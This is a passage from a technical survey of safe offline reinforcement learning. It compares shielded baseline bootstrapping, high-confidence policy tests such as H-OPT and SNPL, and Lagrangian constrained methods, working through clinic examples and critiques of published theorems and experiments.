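Baseline bootstrapping copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, including any dangerous actions it takes there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by combining SPIBB with a shield that blocks actions judged too dangerous. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible at all.

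The method computes an interval for the probability of each possible transition from the log. For every action, it calculates the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. It blocks the action unless this chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the user accepts. It divides the baseline's probability for blocked actions equally among the remaining ones, and SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline.

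Galesloot and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every action the shield allows meets the risk limit in the true environment, if each state has at least one such action. The limit applies to each action separately and does not count risks already taken. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut at each of ten steps, with a 15% chance of disaster each time, and a completely safe route is always available afterwards. At θ = 0.2, the shield allows every shortcut, but a policy that takes all ten has an 80% chance of disaster.

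The improvement guarantee also changes, because it compares the new policy with the shielded baseline instead of the original. In the three-action example, blocking X would produce a shielded baseline that chooses Y with probability 0.6 and Z with probability 0.4. Compared with the original baseline, this gains 0.8 on safety but loses 1.4 on reward. No policy without X could match the original baseline's reward, so a user who required both the shield and the joint guarantee relative to that baseline would have to accept "no solution found". Returning to the original baseline would bring back X.

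Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems, with 1,000 runs per experiment. The shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones with small logs and about as well with large ones. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the shielded methods' average over the worst 1% of runs was higher than the unshielded methods' average over all runs, at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data often failed to reach the goal but avoided the holes.

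The shield has an advantage in these comparisons because it receives information about unsafe states and possible transitions that the ordinary methods do not use. With small logs, this information probably matters more than the intervals. In the random environments, which have at least 800 possible transitions, ten records of an action in a state give an interval of about 0.7 on either side of the estimate, and narrowing that to 0.1 takes roughly 500 records. When no action in a state meets the risk limit, the method allows the least risky action and any others with similar risk, and the theorem no longer applies.

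## Testing a candidate policy on each objective

Baseline bootstrapping limits which policies the search can produce. The other approach does not restrict the search, but tests the resulting policy on logged data that the search did not use. The guarantee depends only on this test, so the candidate can come from any source, even an uninterpretable neural network. However, part of the log must be reserved for the test, and long sequences of decisions can make the test almost useless.

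### Searching for a candidate that can pass

High-confidence policy improvement, the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate policy and the rest to test it. For each policy it considers, the search uses the training trajectories to predict the lower bound that the policy would get from a test set of the planned size. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose predicted bound reaches the floor. If none does, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

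With a small training set, this search tends to overfit: it finds a policy that looks excellent partly by luck and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce the problem by searching only among mixtures of a new policy π and the baseline:

μ(a|s) = u · π(a|s) + (1 − u) · π_b(a|s)

At u = 0.5, if the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4, the candidate policy must take it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm sets u by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising a policy on most of the training data and scoring it on the rest. It does not use the test set for this, so that set can still be used for a single test.

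On the mountain-car problem, the version with a strictly valid bound could improve on the initial policy with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. With 50 trajectories and no cross-validation, it never changed the policy.

### H-OPT, step by step

Thomas and colleagues noted in 2017 that the 2015 algorithm had only one constraint, on the expected return. H-OPT, by Satija and colleagues, is a multi-objective version of that algorithm.

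1. Split the log into a training set and a test set.
2. Learn a new policy from the training set. Any offline method will do, but Satija and colleagues had the best results with the weighted sum under advantage constraints.
3. Mix the new policy with the baseline in steps of 0.1, so that its share is 100%, 90% and so on down to 10%.
4. For each of the ten mixtures, use the test set to compute a lower bound on every objective, with a failure probability of δ/d for each.
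5. Discard every mixture that has a bound below the baseline's measured average on any objective.
6. Return the best remaining mixture according to the user's weights, or the baseline if none remains.

The guarantee is easiest to prove for one candidate π_c and a baseline whose true returns are known. Let L_k be the candidate's lower bound on objective k. The candidate depends only on the training set, so the test trajectories are a fresh sample for judging it, and L_k exceeds ρₖ(π_c) with probability at most δ/d. Now suppose that the procedure releases π_c although it is worse than the baseline on objective k. Then

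L_k ≥ ρₖ(π_b) > ρₖ(π_c)

so the bound on objective k is wrong. By the union bound, the probability that any of the d bounds is wrong is at most δ. This is true for every possible training set, so it is also true on average over them.

Trying ten mixtures on one test set weakens the guarantee. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) present a method for robots that must work with unfamiliar teammates. They test a set of candidates against several cost limits, and avoid this problem by dividing each limit's failure probability by the number of candidates. Choosing the mixture with the training data, as Thomas and colleagues did, would also work.

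### A valid bound or a narrow one

Satija and colleagues tried two lower bounds. The first is an empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes account of the measured variance. Each weighted return X is capped at c, giving Y = min(X, c). If the capped returns have average Ȳ and standard deviation s over n trajectories, the bound is

Ȳ − s · √( 2·ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

It holds for any sample size as long as the weighted returns are independent and never negative. The second bound comes from Student's t-test:

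X̄ − t · s / √n

where X̄ and s now describe the uncapped returns, and t is a quantile of Student's distribution, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. This bound assumes that the average is normally distributed.

The clinic's reversed policy has an estimated success rate of 0.66, compared with a known baseline rate of 0.54. The Bernstein cap is 4, which leaves every outcome unchanged.

| Bound | Lower bound with 2,000 patients | Patients needed to reach 0.54 |
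|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.551 | 1,665 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.561 | 1,455 |
| Student's t | 0.610 | 345 |

Satija and colleagues found that the Bernstein version returned very conservative policies, so they used the t-test in all their experiments. They accept that the failure rate could then exceed δ in theory, but consider this unlikely in practice. Their cap, c, which they fixed at 0.5, may have contributed to the conservative results. The bound can never exceed its cap, so in the clinic no policy's bound could have reached 0.54, however many patients there were. Thomas and colleagues used the training data to choose the cap and considered only values of 1 or more.

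Some evidence suggests that the t-test is safe for benefits. Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean in 100,000 trials. The Bernstein-type bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, had an error rate near 5% throughout.

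Skew has the opposite effect for harms, because the user needs an upper bound on the mean of a quantity with a long upper tail. If the clinic tests the reversed policy with 100 patients, the t-test's 95% lower bound on success is wrong about 3% of the time, but its upper bound on side effects is wrong about 13% of the time. That 13% is the chance that no patient on B in the log has a side effect, which makes the policy look almost harmless. Entering the harm as a negative reward doesn't help, because it only mirrors the distribution. The clinic could instead compute a lower bound on the share of patients without side effects, which tends to err on the cautious side, but the variance would be nearly seven times as large.

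A better estimator can recover some of the lost precision. In their main experiments, Satija and colleagues used doubly robust estimation, which combines importance weighting with a model's predictions. For a single decision, with m(a) as the predicted outcome of action a, each record contributes

Σ_a π(a|s) · m(a) + weight · (outcome − m(action taken))

The weight now multiplies only the prediction error. If the clinic's model predicted both success rates correctly, the variance for the reversed policy would fall from 1.83 to 0.68. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the baseline's action probabilities are correct and the model was fitted to other records.

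### When mixing with the baseline helps

In a one-step problem such as the clinic's, mixing makes H-OPT's test harder to pass. A mixture with a 10% share of the reversed policy improves success by 0.012 instead of 0.12, but the margin of its t-test shrinks much less, from 0.050 to 0.019 with 2,000 patients. The mixture needs about 5,150 patients for a 50% chance of passing, compared with 345 for the reversed policy, because H-OPT bounds the mixture's own return. A test of the paired difference would need about 275 patients for either policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses such a test, with separate data for learning and testing. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the test's error rate stayed at or below the permitted 5%.

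Mixing helps most when episodes are long. The average squared weight roughly measures how much information is lost by weighting. If it is 10, then 1,000 trajectories give about as much information as 100 from the new policy itself. The table shows this average when every step of an episode offers the clinic's choice between A and B.

| Share of the reversed policy | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
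|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 87 | 7,500 |
| 100% | 3.25 | 131,000 | 17 billion |

After 20 steps, no realistic log would be large enough to test the reversed policy, but a mixture that gives it a 10% share can be tested with little loss of precision. The loss would be much larger in episodes of 200 steps, the maximum length in Satija and colleagues' grids, where the same mixture would have an average squared weight of about 86.

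Mixing can also produce behaviour that neither policy shows on its own, because the mixture draws an action afresh at every step. If the baseline passes an obstacle on the left and the new policy passes it on the right, a mixture may switch between left and right in front of it and do worse than both. A valid test guards against releasing such a mixture but doesn't improve its behaviour.

### Goal outcomes, guardrails and paired scores

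Cho, Pop, Evnine and Kallus designed *SNPL*, short for safe noisy policy learning, for digital experiments with small effects and many candidate policies. It deals with one-step decisions. Each record contains a person's characteristics, the treatment they received and several outcomes between 0 and 1. The experimenters know the probability of each treatment, and it never falls below some positive minimum.

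The user names one goal outcome to maximise and a set of guardrail outcomes to protect. An outcome can be both, and making the goal a guardrail as well ensures that the algorithm recommends a change only with evidence that the goal will not suffer. If π₀ is the baseline and π̂ is the policy the algorithm returns, the algorithm is safe if, for every sample size,

Pr( Vⱼ(π̂) < (1 + wⱼ) · Vⱼ(π₀) for at least one guardrail j ) ≤ δ

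where Vⱼ is the average of outcome j and wⱼ sets the tolerated loss. A weaker, asymptotic definition requires this only in the limit of large samples, which permits narrower bounds based on the normal distribution.

As before, each person's paired score for a guardrail is the new policy's weighted outcome minus (1 + wⱼ) times the baseline's. Suppose a trial assigns two treatments with equal probability, the baseline gives everyone the first, and wⱼ = 0. Anyone who would also get the first treatment under the new policy then has a score of exactly zero. Only people the two policies would treat differently add noise, which helps when the new policy changes treatment for a small minority.

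The lower bounds computed from these scores hold jointly for all guardrails and all policies in a list fixed in advance. The best list depends on the data, but choosing a few promising candidates from the same records would invalidate the bounds. Listing every candidate instead makes the bounds loose when there are thousands.

*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) found that doubly robust estimates can be inconsistent, meaning that their error need not vanish as the data grow, if the outcome model has taken even one training step on the records used for evaluation. In the experiments of *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), fitting the outcome model on separate data made the estimates even more over-optimistic when the policy still came from the evaluation data.

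### Adding noise so that all the data can serve twice

Cho and colleagues solve this with a tool from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing any individual's record. A randomised selection is ε-stable if replacing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. (This ε is unrelated to the budget in baseline bootstrapping.) A selection that hardly depends on any one record cannot closely fit the noise in the log, so bounds computed from the same log need only a small correction.

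The correction replaces δ with a stricter level:

δ′ = (δ − τ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε · √( n·ln(2/τ) / 2 ) )

where τ is a free number between 0 and δ that the algorithm chooses to make δ′ as large as possible. In their experiments, Cho and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1/√n, which gives δ′ ≈ 0.081. If the selection had used a separate log, the chance of a wrong bound would be at most 8.1%. Reusing the same log multiplies this by at most about 1.21 and adds 0.15 percentage points, which brings the total to 10%.

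The algorithm tests the candidates one at a time. For each candidate, it takes the lowest of the lower bounds across the guardrails, adds random noise, and keeps the candidate if the result is above a threshold of zero plus separate noise. It stops after keeping ten. It then recomputes the kept policies' bounds at level δ′, without noise, and discards any policy with a bound at or below zero. It returns the remaining policy with the best estimated goal outcome, or the baseline if none remains.

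The amount of noise needed for stability depends on B, the most that one record can change a candidate's lowest bound. If at most η policies are kept, the threshold needs noise of scale 2Bη/ε and each candidate needs noise of scale 4Bη/ε. With 12,000 records and the published settings for the finite-sample version, these scales are about 63 and 125. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the noise is much larger than any difference between candidates, and the selection is close to random. Cho and colleagues point out that the noise shrinks as the number of records grows, but by their formulas, reducing each candidate's noise to a scale of 0.01 would take nearly two trillion records.

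The safety guarantee does not suffer from this, since a random selection is perfectly stable. But it changes the explanation of the experimental results.

### The text-message trial

SNPL's text-message experiment used data from a trial with about 1.2 million records. The company had assigned two treatments with equal probability and measured user retention and the cost of sending messages. Most of the records were used to build the 2,949 candidate policies, which approximate the best available trade-offs between retention and cost, leaving about 13,000 records for selection and testing.

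Retention was both the goal and a guardrail, and cost was the second guardrail. Cho and colleagues sampled with replacement from the 13,000 records at various sample sizes, repeated each comparison 300 times, and treated estimates from the entire dataset as the true values. They compared SNPL with a union-bound correction for all candidates and with three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for the search.

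The detection rate is the share of runs in which a method returns something other than the baseline. With finite-sample guarantees and 8,000 records, SNPL's detection rate was more than 0.6 higher than the best alternative's, a 300% increase. With 12,000 records, SNPL's detection rate was 0.993, while no other method exceeded 0.34, and its average gain in retention was 150% larger than the best alternative's.

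The advantage was smaller with asymptotic guarantees. At 1,000 records, SNPL's detection rate was about 0.3 higher, a 50% increase, and at 4,000 records the union-bound correction achieved larger gains. Data splitting was also unsafe with 500 records or fewer. Up to 44% of the policies it returned violated a guardrail, because the normal approximation is poor for such small test sets.

Testing only ten candidates roughly halves the number of records needed for a given margin, compared with correcting for all 2,949. Data splitting tests just one candidate, and with 12,000 records and a 25% search set, its margins are about 12% narrower than SNPL's. SNPL's tests are therefore less precise, so its advantage over splitting probably comes from having ten chances to find a policy that passes, whereas splitting relies on one noisy choice. *CSPI-MT* (2024), an earlier method from some of the same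 researchers for policies that treat everyone above some cutoff, already tested several cutoffs to make the choice more robust.

If the selection was close to random, the company could have done as well by picking ten candidates at random before looking at the test data, then testing each at δ/10 without added noise. This would have needed slightly fewer records than SNPL, which must use the stricter δ′ in place of δ. It works only if many candidates are good, which is plausible here because they were built from over a million other records.

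A synthetic experiment with 1,000 records per run fits this explanation. Its effects were larger relative to the noise, and its candidate policies were simple cutoff rules that had not been optimised beforehand.

| Method | Detection, 2,500 candidates | Gain, 2,500 candidates | Detection, 500 candidates | Gain, 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% search, 75% test | 0.51 | 0.051 | 0.47 | 0.046 |
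| Correction for all candidates | 0.54 | 0.036 | 0.63 | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.021 |

SNPL's detection rate is about a fifth, however many candidates there are. That looks more like the chance that a small random draw contains a policy good enough to pass than the result of a selection that uses the data effectively, which should also benefit from strong signals. Cho and colleagues conclude that SNPL is suited to weak signals and many candidates, which may still be right.

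### What a test needs, compared with baseline bootstrapping

The proof for a fixed candidate uses neither a model of the environment nor the Markov property, so the test works with continuous or partially observed states. It also works for systems with no useful table of states, such as the language models to which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and test. The proven form of baseline bootstrapping, by contrast, needs a finite set of states and enough records of each action it changes.

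The test needs the right action probabilities. A hospital might sort patients into groups and estimate how often doctors chose each drug in each group. If the doctors also reacted to something the groups leave out, such as how ill a patient looked, the weights are wrong and the test can pass a harmful policy. If the log instead came from software that saw only the groups, the test would remain valid even if the grouping broke the Markov property, though the theory of baseline bootstrapping would not.

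The two approaches also fail under different conditions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating a policy requires data only on the situations and actions it leads to, while finding a good policy requires data on those the best policy would lead to. A test can therefore sometimes certify a policy that could not have been found from the logged data. But the test weights whole trajectories, so it loses power sharply as episodes grow longer or the candidate moves away from the baseline. Baseline bootstrapping pools the data on each state from all trajectories that pass through it, which probably helps explain why, with tuned settings, it gained more than H-OPT on the long grid episodes.

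A user can combine baseline bootstrapping with a test on held-out data. Bootstrapping on the training set would produce a candidate that stays close to the baseline where data are scarce, which tends to keep the weights moderate. Testing that candidate on the remaining records would provide a guarantee that does not depend on the fitted model. The test would still need many more trajectories for episodes of 200 decisions than for episodes of one decision.

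## Lagrangian games with fitted Q evaluation

An older approach from constrained optimisation penalises each unit of harm and adjusts the penalty until the resulting policy keeps to a fixed limit. It does not test the finished policy, as H-OPT does, or limit how far the policy can move where data are scarce, as S-OPT does. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) used this approach in an algorithm for logged data and proved a bound that covers the main objective and every constraint.

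### A price for each limit

Le and colleagues treat the main objective as a cost too. Let C(π) be the expected main cost of policy π, and Gᵢ(π) its expected cost on constraint i, which must not exceed an absolute threshold τᵢ. With m constraints, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ₁(G₁(π) − τ₁) + … + λ_m(G_m(π) − τ_m)

Each multiplier λᵢ is zero or positive, and each unit of cost i adds λᵢ to L. Once the multipliers are fixed, minimising L is an ordinary problem with a single objective.

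Fixed prices are not enough, however. Suppose the clinic takes the failure rate as its main cost and has an absolute limit of 0.09 on side effects. A policy that gives B with probability q then has

L = 0.5 − 0.2q + λ(0.05q − 0.04)

The turning point for the Lagrange multiplier is 4, as it was for the weight on side effects in the clinic's combined score. Below 4, it is best to give everyone B, and above 4, to give everyone A. The best policy within the limit gives B to 80% of patients, but no value of the multiplier makes that policy the only optimal one.

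Le and colleagues therefore set up a repeated game. In each round, a policy player picks the policy with the lowest L at the current multipliers, and a multiplier player then raises the multiplier of any constraint that this policy violates. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies played. Because L is linear in both the mixture and the multipliers, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the mixture at equilibrium solves the constrained problem. This result requires at least one policy that strictly satisfies every constraint and a high enough upper bound on the multipliers.

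### Raising the price after a violation

The user chooses that upper bound, B, for the sum of the multipliers. A dummy constraint that no policy can violate takes up whatever part of B the real constraints do not need. After each round, the algorithm updates every multiplier with a rule known as exponentiated gradient:

λᵢ ← B · λᵢ · e^(η·zᵢ) / Σⱼ λⱼ · e^(η·zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the estimated cost minus its limit, and η is the learning rate. With B = 10, η = 10 and exact cost estimates, the clinic's game starts like this:

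| Round | Multiplier | Policy played | Side effects minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | Always A | −0.04 |
| 2 | 4.01 | Always A | −0.04 |
| 3 | 3.10 | Always B | +0.01 |
| 4 | 3.32 | Always B | +0.01 |
| 5 | 3.54 | Always B | +0.01 |
| 6 | 3.78 | Always B | +0.01 |
| 7 | 4.01 | Always A | −0.04 |

From round 2 on, the game repeats a cycle of one round of treatment A and four of treatment B, so the mixture approaches the best policy, which gives treatment B to 80% of patients. If the bound B on the multiplier were only 3, the multiplier could never reach 4, so the policy player would choose treatment B in every round and side effects would stay at 0.10.

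In the paper, the exponent has a minus sign, so a violation would lower the multiplier. Starting at 5, the clinic's multiplier would then rise towards 10 and keep everyone on A, for a success rate of 0.50 instead of 0.66. If it started below 4, it would fall towards zero, and the clinic would break its limit in every round. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, although it also appears in an alternative version of the algorithm in the appendix. The convergence proof assumes a multiplier player who maximises L, which requires a plus sign, and the published experiments converged.

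### Learning and evaluating policies by regression

The policy player uses fitted Q iteration, an established method that learns a policy through a series of regressions. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future cost of taking action a in state s and choosing the cheapest actions afterwards. For each record of a state s, an action a, the costs c and g, and the next state s′, the algorithm computes a target from the previous estimate:

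y = c + λ·g + γ · min over a′ of Q_{k−1}(s′, a′)

It then fits a new function Q_k that predicts these targets from s and a, and repeats this K times. The final policy takes the action with the lowest Q in each state.

The multiplier player needs to know what that policy costs on each constraint. For this, Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q evaluation, which replaces the minimum with the action that the policy would take:

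y = c + γ · Q_{k−1}(s′, π(s′))

Suppose a record has a cost of 0, and the previous estimates for its next state are 0.3 for action A and 0.1 for action B. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.09 in fitted Q iteration and 0.27 in an evaluation of the policy that always chooses A. The algorithm evaluates the main cost and each constraint cost separately.

Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities, and it avoids the product of ratios that makes importance weighting noisy in long episodes. In a driving simulation with up to 469 steps per logged episode, importance weighting usually estimated a deterministic policy's cost as zero. But fitted Q evaluation can be biased if the regression cannot represent the true costs, and it produces a single number without a margin of error. Taking the minimum over actions in fitted Q iteration also favours actions whose costs the regression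 underestimates, and the algorithm has nothing like S-OPT's budget to limit shifts towards those actions.

### When the game stops

After each round, the algorithm calculates how much either player could still gain. L_max is the highest value of L that any allowed multipliers could give against the current mixture. L_min is the lowest value that any policy could give against the average of the multipliers so far, and finding it takes another run of fitted Q iteration. The algorithm stops when the difference between L_max and L_min, called the duality gap, is at most a chosen ω.

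After 11 rounds in the clinic, the mixture gives B to 8 patients in 11 and is within the limit, so L_max is its failure rate, 0.355. The average multiplier is 3.68, and the best reply to it is to always give B. This makes L_min = 0.30 + 3.68 × 0.01 = 0.337, so the gap is 0.018. Further rounds reduce the gap to about 0.0045, where it stays because the multiplier keeps cycling. Reducing it further requires a smaller learning rate. Le and colleagues proved that, with a suitable learning rate, 16B²Ḡ²·ln(m + 1)/ω² rounds are enough to reduce the gap to ω, where Ḡ is the largest possible constraint cost. For ω = 0.01, B = 10 and Ḡ = 1, that is about 11 million rounds, though their experiments needed far fewer.

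The clinic uses the mixture by drawing one of its policies at random and following it. The limit therefore holds on average over the mixture, but single members can break it. If the clinic draws again for each patient, the expected side-effect rate is 0.09. If it draws once and keeps the result for a year, the rate has an 80% chance of being 0.10. For users who want a single policy, Le and colleagues suggest picking the best member according to its estimated costs. In the clinic, the only member within the limit is the policy "always A", whose success rate of 0.50 is below the baseline's 0.54.

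### Reading the end-to-end theorem

Let π* be the best policy that meets the limits and π̂ the mixture that the algorithm returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the log is large enough,

C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + ω + (4 + B) · γ/(1 − γ)³ · ( √β · ε + 2γ^(K/2) · V̄ )

and, for every constraint,

Gᵢ(π̂) ≤ τᵢ + 2(V̄ + ω)/B + √γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) · ( √β · ε + 2γ^(K/2) · V̄/√(1 − γ) )

The duality gap ω is the error left by stopping the game early. The terms with γ^(K/2) come from stopping the regressions after K repetitions, and more computation can make them arbitrarily small. The Bellman error ε is the average error in one regression due to limited data. The factors with 1 − γ measure how much regression errors build up over an episode. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million and 1/(1 − γ)^(3/2) is a thousand. The concentration coefficient β measures how well the data cover the problem.

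As printed, the second bound is useless because it allows a violation of more than twice Ḡ, the largest constraint cost any policy could have. V̄ stands for C̄ + BḠ, where C̄ is the largest possible main cost, so V̄/B equals C̄/B + Ḡ and never falls below Ḡ. A lemma in the appendix limits the estimated violation to 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which shrinks as B grows, but the last step of the proof replaces C̄ with the larger V̄ for no apparent reason. Since the main cost lies between 0 and C̄, the lemma's argument even gives (C̄ + 2ω)/B.

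With the lemma's constant, a larger B enforces the limits more strictly but requires more data. The proof requires at least 5,136 · V̄⁴/ε² records, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Suppose γ = 0.99, each cost is at most 1 per step, and B = 10, so C̄ and Ḡ are 100 and V̄ is 1,100. Reducing the regression error in the constraint to 1% of the range then requires an ε of about 0.001, even with the best possible coverage, and therefore more than 10²¹ records. The multiplier term alone would still allow a violation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Increasing B to 200 would reduce that violation to 1 but require over 100,000 times as many records.

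The theorem also assumes that the regression functions can represent every target exactly. Without this assumption, an error remains however large the log is. The proof also seems to have a gap, because it applies a result for independent records to regression targets that the algorithm computed from those same records. The required sample size accounts for K regressions on each cost, but not for the many rounds of the game. This is again the problem of searching and testing on the same data, and using fresh records for each regression in each round would avoid it.

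### The concentration coefficient

The coefficient β compares what any policy could encounter with what the log is likely to contain. For m steps, let β(m) be the largest possible ratio between the probability of a state and action after m steps, under any sequence of policies, and the share of that state and action in the data distribution. Then

β = (1 − γ)² · Σ m · γ^(m−1) · β(m)

which is a weighted average of the β(m) over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It cannot be less than 1.

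Coverage in this sense can be good even when importance weighting is impractical. Suppose an episode has 20 treatment choices in the clinic, and earlier choices do not affect who arrives next. Always giving B makes B five times as common as in the log at every step, so β is 5, but the importance weight of a trajectory of all B choices is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

A second example, the combination lock, has the opposite result. An agent must move right many times in a row to reach a reward, and one move left returns it to the start. If the baseline moves left half the time and the lock needs 20 correct moves, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. The coefficient is very large, and a log of ordinary size contains no information about the reward.

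Satija and colleagues object that nobody can check this coefficient in practice. It covers every sequence of policies, including ones that lead to states the baseline never visits, and the log has no data for estimating how likely those states are. If any policy can reach a state and action that the data distribution leaves out, β is infinite. For example, β is infinite if doctors never prescribe a certain dangerous dose, even if no sensible policy would use it.

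Under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees nearly the best reward available within the limits, and that each cost approximately stays within its absolute limit. It doesn't guarantee that a policy learned from a small log is no worse than the baseline. If a user set each limit to the baseline's true cost, the best policy within the limits would be at least as good as the baseline. The theorem would then give a guarantee relative to the baseline, but only up to all the error terms above, one of which the user cannot calculate. The algorithm also never returns "no solution found". If the clinic set a limit of 0.04, which even the policy "always A" exceeds, the multiplier would rise towards its maximum and the algorithm would return "always A".

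### FrozenLake and CarRacing

Le and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations. One, FrozenLake, is an 8-by-8 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The log had 5,000 trajectories, and the limit on the probability of falling was 0.1, about 75% of the baseline's. The duality gap closed quickly. In simulation, the returned policies always met the safety limit and eventually reached the goal about as well as an agent trained online without the constraint. They also beat the baseline on both measures.

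The two objectives hardly conflict here, because falling into a hole ends the episode and so prevents the agent from reaching the goal. The data may also have had unusually good coverage. According to the appendix, the baseline chose its action at random 95% of the time, which is more exploration than a hospital's log would contain, though the main text describes the baseline as a shortest-path policy with random mistakes added.

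CarRacing was a harder task, with images of 96 by 96 pixels as states and 12 combinations of steering, acceleration and braking as actions. The log had 94,000 steps in about 1,500 trajectories. One constraint limited braking and the other limited distance from the centre of the lane. Each limit was about 75% of the corresponding cost of an agent trained online without constraints. The mixture exceeded the braking limit in the first few rounds, then met both limits while its main cost came close to that of the unconstrained agent.

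Searching over fixed Lagrange multipliers worked much less well. Only about 10% of the policies that fitted Q iteration produced this way met both limits, and none of those from a second learning method did. In CarRacing, fitted Q evaluation was also clearly more accurate than importance weighting and two doubly robust estimators, while in FrozenLake it was about as accurate as the best of them. These results are good evidence that the game finds useful trade-offs, but they do not measure how often the algorithm fails over many logs, which δ is supposed to limit.

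### The rerun on random grids

Satija and colleagues measured the Lagrangian method's failure rate on the 100 random grids they had used for S-OPT. They adapted Le and colleagues' public code, set B to 10, ran 250 rounds and compared three learning rates. The method often returned policies that were worse than the baseline on at least one objective, especially when it had little data. With small datasets, none of the settings they tried gave a low failure rate, even though the duality gap had converged.

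The algorithm can fail often even when the gap converges, because it calculates the gap from estimated costs. If the estimates are wrong, the two players reach an equilibrium for the estimated costs rather than the true ones.

The regression error ε is a likelier cause than the concentration coefficient, which Satija and colleagues blame, because ε grows as the log shrinks. They say the coefficient can be arbitrarily high when data are scarce. But as Le and colleagues define it, the coefficient depends on the baseline and the environment, so it is the same for 10 trajectories as for 2,000. The algorithm treats a cost estimate the same way whichever of these log sizes it comes from.

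The comparison is not entirely fair to the Lagrangian method. It aims at an absolute limit, but failure on these grids was defined relative to the baseline, so a policy could keep to the two-step limit on pits and still count as a failure. The settings listed for the rerun do not include the limits given to the Lagrangian method. B may also have been too small. Reaching the goal earned 1,000, so if the rewards kept their original scale, the term 2C̄/B was 200, twice the largest possible discounted pit cost.

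None of this helps a user who has 10 trajectories and wants a policy no worse than the current one. The rerun is a relevant warning for that user, and S-OPT did much better on the same grids. The theorem requires far more data than any of these logs contained, so the rerun isn't evidence against it.

### Newer methods and the missing certificate

Later research has reduced the need for coverage. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, point out that the multiplier update needs the cost of every policy that arises during the game, including poor ones with hardly any records. Their method treats the frequencies of states and actions as unknowns in a linear program and needs only data that cover an optimal policy. The log can therefore lack records of a dangerous dose if the optimal policy never uses it. The number of records needed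 grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error in reward and constraints.

This is an improvement, but the user must know an upper bound on how much more often any state and action occur together under an optimal policy than in the log. The optimal policy is unknown in advance, so the user cannot check this bound from the log. Ko and colleagues also proved that games of this type can settle on a false equilibrium, even if the functions available to the algorithm include the optimal solution. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, a 2026 paper on learning from human preferences, lists several other offline constrained methods with rigorous guarantees.

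*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) removes off-policy evaluation from the game. Its method, O3SRL, allows only a few values of the multiplier, for example five between 0 and 5. A bandit algorithm chooses among them and gradually learns from the results which values do best in the game. Each round takes one call to a policy-learning method, compared with two such calls and four evaluations in the older algorithm.

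Under the O3SRL theorem, the average policy and multiplier are close to an equilibrium. The theorem takes the policy-learning method's average error over logs as given, and requires the method to produce an unbiased estimate of its own policy's value. The guarantee therefore still assumes accurate policy evaluation.

Chemingui and colleagues also argue that any maximum for the multiplier leads to an equivalent problem. The clinic is a counterexample, since any multiplier below 4 always leads to treatment B. The choice of maximum also mattered in their own tests. In a simulated drone task, the average cost was 13 times the cost limit with a maximum of 2, but 0.23 times the cost limit with a maximum of 5.

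The version they tested departs further from the theorem, because it returns the last policy instead of the average. In the clinic's game, the last policy breaks the limit in four out of five rounds. O3SRL changes its policy only slightly in each round, which may smooth out such jumps, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

On eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost met the limit on every task. However, each average comes from three training runs. On one drone task, the mean cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Because costs cannot be negative, two of the runs must have had costs close to zero and the third a cost about twice the limit. On seven further tasks, O3SRL met the limit in six.

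Other methods keep the policy close to the baseline or evaluate each state separately. *Don't Trade Off Safety*, a 2025 paper on constrained offline learning, bounds the cost of a policy that stays close to the one that generated the data, and concludes that the new policy is at least as safe. But closeness alone cannot guarantee that the new policy is no less safe. In the clinic, a small increase in the probability of B, from 0.20 to 0.25, raises side effects from 0.060 to 0.0625.

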